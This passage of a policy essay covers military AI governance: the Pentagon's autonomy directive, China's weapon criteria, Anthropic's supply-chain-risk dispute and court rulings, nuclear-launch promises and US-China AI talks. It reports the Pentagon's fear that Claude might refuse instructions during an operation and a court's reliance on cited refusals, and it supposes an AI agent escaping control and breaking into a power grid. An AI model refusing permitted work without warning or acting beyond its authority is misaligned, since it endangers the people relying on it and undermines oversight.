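In July 2026, Just Security argued for updating the directive's definitions instead of overhauling them. Since then, the Pentagon has faced more pressure to move quickly. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that on 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would supply autonomous systems across the armed forces. The command does not exist yet, but Hegseth's memorandum calls for a path to it by 1 October 2027 and a new way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding,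 according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army has ordered faster work on autonomous fires and combat vehicles, which it wants to field by the 2028 fiscal year. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders have set further near-term deadlines.

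It is unclear how the two reviews will fit into this faster process. Officials with a deadline may see the reviews as an obstacle, and the waiver allows officials to legally bypass them.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has found that the Pentagon does not always follow a weaker policy, a 2021 memo with six principles for responsible AI. For a report published in October 2026, the GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts.

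Ten projects, some at an early stage, are too few to represent the whole department. The memo also has less force than the directive, and Alissa Czyz, who led the GAO's work, stressed that the memo was not a department instruction. But a shortage of qualified staff could also weaken a compulsory review, because officials would have to rely on what the weapon's developers told them.

A law would be harder to change than a directive. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill to preserve human accountability and judgment in military AI, and another to protect soldiers' skills. Congress had passed neither bill by late November, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

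### What China would ban

China set out its criteria in a 2022 paper for the UN talks. It listed five basic characteristics of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

1. It carries enough force to kill.
2. No human intervenes in or controls any part of its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations or targets.
5. It can learn from its surroundings and extend its abilities beyond what people expect.

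China wanted to prohibit such weapons, but it would accept highly autonomous weapons that stay under human control, comply with the law of war and allow a person to suspend them at any time.

The paper does not make clear whether a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable. If all five are required, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to build, since a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills indiscriminately also endangers its own side. The table applies this narrow reading to four weapons and compares it with the American directive.

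| Weapon | US directive | China's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's missile defence under a crew's supervision | No special review | Acceptable, if the crew can stop it |
| A drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked | No special review | Probably acceptable while the pilot can call off the attack |
| A drone with no radio link that searches for military trucks | Special review | Neither clearly acceptable nor unacceptable |
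| A drone with no radio link that learns in flight and attacks anyone it finds | Special review, which it should fail | Unacceptable |

The drone in the third row resembles the one that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Nobody can suspend it, so it fails China's test for an acceptable weapon. But it attacks only certain types of object and does not learn in flight, so it lacks two of the five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. Under the American directive, it would go to reviewers, who could approve it. Neither government's published limit clearly forbids the kind of autonomous drone that armies now have most reason to use.

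The directive at least sets requirements that American officers must meet before using a weapon. China's criteria are a negotiating position and do not bind even its own army. China is not known to have a comparable review, so outsiders cannot tell which weapons its generals would refuse to build.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Talks over the terms for using Claude broke down the following winter. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that it would not be used in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance.

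Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Varella also quotes him as saying that the oversight needed to protect civilians and troops does not exist. Anthropic could drop both objections if models and oversight improved.

The Pentagon argues that a military supplier should not decide which lawful operations its customer may carry out. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC in November that Anthropic would not allow its software to be used to manage battles or develop weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions would go much further than the two exceptions Anthropic describes. The department also feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, causing deaths.

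On 3 March 2026, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed his department to exclude the company's products from its contracts. Governments normally use this label for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products and set itself a 30 September deadline to end all activities involving the company. Meanwhile, American forces continued to use Claude in the war with Iran.

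Hours after the government moved against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to Varella, the reported wording bars the use of OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restricts the Pentagon only where other rules already do. Directive 3000.09 requires human *judgment*, and the United States opposed the term "human control" at the UN in March, so the Pentagon could argue that its policy rarely triggers the restriction. It could also change the policy without asking OpenAI.

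### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco permanently blocked the first. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system. Lin found that the government had acted "based on a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic and had violated its right to free speech. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called the designation unlawful retaliation.

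On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The act covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that the government did not have to prove hostile intent. The majority also found it reasonable to fear a refusal during an operation, based on two pieces of evidence described in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a potential military operation would breach its terms.

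Some of the evidence was weaker than this suggests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also found that the department had skipped mandatory steps before acting, but treated this as a harmless error. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did require malicious intent.

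Both rulings can stand because the courts applied different laws. The courts disagree more directly about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out, whereas the appeals court found that it had acted because the company refused a contract term.

The restrictions under the second law remain in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government might use the same reasoning against other American suppliers whose own restrictions conflict with its operational needs. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny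 Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

### Should a supplier be able to set the limit?

A serious democratic objection to letting companies decide how an army fights is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Executives usually cannot see the intelligence behind an operation, and they may drop a principle when they need the revenue. An army would also struggle to plan if every supplier of fuel, radios and software set its own conditions.

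A manufacturer may know better than its customer where a product fails. If a company's engineers believe that their model cannot tell a combatant from a civilian, the company has a good reason not to sell it for choosing targets. Some drug companies similarly refuse to supply their products for executions. A state that is refused can still buy from another company or build its own system.

If a company states its limits before signing a contract, officers can choose a different tool for the forbidden task. But if software unexpectedly refuses an instruction halfway through a rescue, people could die before anyone finds a replacement. The appeals court's worry about refusals was therefore reasonable, but it is a stronger reason not to depend on Claude in combat than to keep it out of defence work where a refusal would only cause a delay.

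A supplier should be free to refuse in advance to sell for a use it considers dangerous, but not to change how a product behaves during an operation without warning. The government should be free to buy from another supplier. Excluding the first supplier from other defence work as well could discourage companies from admitting that their products are unreliable, which an army needs to know.

Company policies are a poor substitute for law, because the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier. If five companies could provide a suitable model and each had a 70% chance of refusing, independently of the others, all five would refuse only about 17% of the time. A company also cannot easily enforce its own limit if it has no access to a model running on military systems. In an article cited by Varella, Jessica Dorsey, Elke Schwarz and three other academics argue that companies cannot be the last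 line of resistance to unreasonable government demands.

### Promises about nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not legally binding and did not define control. It also did not provide for inspections, so either government could abandon it in secret.

The promise also covers only the final decision, so a president would keep it by giving the order personally, even if he accepted the software's warning of an attack without checking it. A more useful promise would also require a person to confirm the warning independently.

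Russia was not part of the Lima statement. In 2025 it voted against Mexico's UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. The vote is weak evidence that Russia wants to automate launch decisions, because the United States, Britain and France also voted against the resolution after promising to keep humans in control. Nuclear powers may have opposed it because they do not want other states to set rules for their command systems. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments.

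Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had an opportunity to go further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They agreed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, with no timetable. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, Reuters, 2026) reports that the leaders announced no arms-control commitments and that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. Russia therefore took on no new obligation about AI in nuclear command, but the promised dialogue would be an obvious place to ask for one.

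### Declarations on military AI

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. The endorsing states promise, among other things, to review the legality of their systems, test them, train staff to resist automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

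The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors. A state could follow all of its recommendations and still use weapons that choose human targets. Its main value is probably that it gives military officials a checklist to use at home and helps allies agree on common standards.

The United States also easily changed the declaration's text. The first version asked states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that sentence before opening the declaration for endorsement in November 2023. The sentence went further than the later Lima statement because "actions critical to informing" a decision could include assessing a missile warning.

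The United States had presented the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague. The Netherlands and South Korea organised the summits to bring governments, companies and researchers together. The United States and China supported the first summit's call to action, which set out broad concerns and modest requests.

At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". It included the sentence on nuclear weapons that the United States had removed from its own declaration. China did not endorse the blueprint, but Xi agreed to the narrower statement with Biden two months later. China may have objected to another part of the blueprint, but it was evidently willing to make some promise about human control of nuclear weapons. A third summit followed in Spain in February 2026.

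Governments choose whether to endorse each new REAIM document, so a more demanding text may attract fewer endorsements. The summits can still spread good practice and bring together officials from rival countries, but they give a state little assurance about what its rival is building.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026 and discussed it again during trade consultations in September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the September exchanges candid and constructive. When Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

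The incident channel could be useful if it works quickly. If an American company lost control of an AI agent and it broke into a Chinese power company, a prompt warning might stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as a deliberate attack. But as late as 17 November, public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear whether a navy would have to report an autonomous boat that fired by mistake, though a few minutes could matter most in that kind of accident.

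The US and Chinese governments had said their next high-level exchange would take place by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a meeting of the National Committee on US-China Relations in November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, which might count as the promised exchange. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session.

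By the American account, delegating military decisions to AI came up in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement from the same interview with Bessent. In the first, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

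These versions differ greatly. Suppose a general orders an offensive and sends 1,000 drones that choose their own targets. The general has complied with the second version, because a human launched the operation. The first version might forbid the attack, but only if "involved" means more than giving the initial order. An officer who approves each target in 20 seconds would be involved under either version.

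The Chinese account was more general. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) cites Xinhua's report that Xi urged the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". The quoted passage does not mention military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Without an agreed text, each government could later claim that it had promised less than the other believed.

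The Chinese and US armed forces also have their own working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss how to avoid misunderstandings and miscalculation, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). This group would be a sensible place to agree on what happens when an autonomous system fires by mistake, because its members could check with the units involved more easily than Treasury officials could.

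### A proposed agency for frontier AI

Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries want a broader arrangement for frontier AI, the most capable models available. According to IPS Journal, they propose common safety protocols, mandatory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency. The agency would set standards and coordinate a response when a system crossed a dangerous capability threshold.

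It is not clear whether the proposal covers military use. If it applied to every frontier model before release, evaluators could examine a model such as Claude before an army connected it to a targeting system, and might find that it invents facts or ignores limits on its authority. But testing before release could not show how much time officers would later spend checking the model's recommendations. If military models were exempt, the proposal would not subject them even to this testing.

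In either case, the agency would be less relevant to the drones in Ukraine. Their targeting software does not need a frontier model, so a threshold based on general capability would probably not cover it. States would still need separate rules for autonomous weapons.

American support looks unlikely for now. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). After the summit he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China and said that both countries wanted moderate safety rules, so he may accept a bilateral arrangement while rejecting an international agency. The agency's founders could begin without the United States, but they would need another way to examine American models before release, such as requiring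 an evaluation before the models could be sold in member countries.
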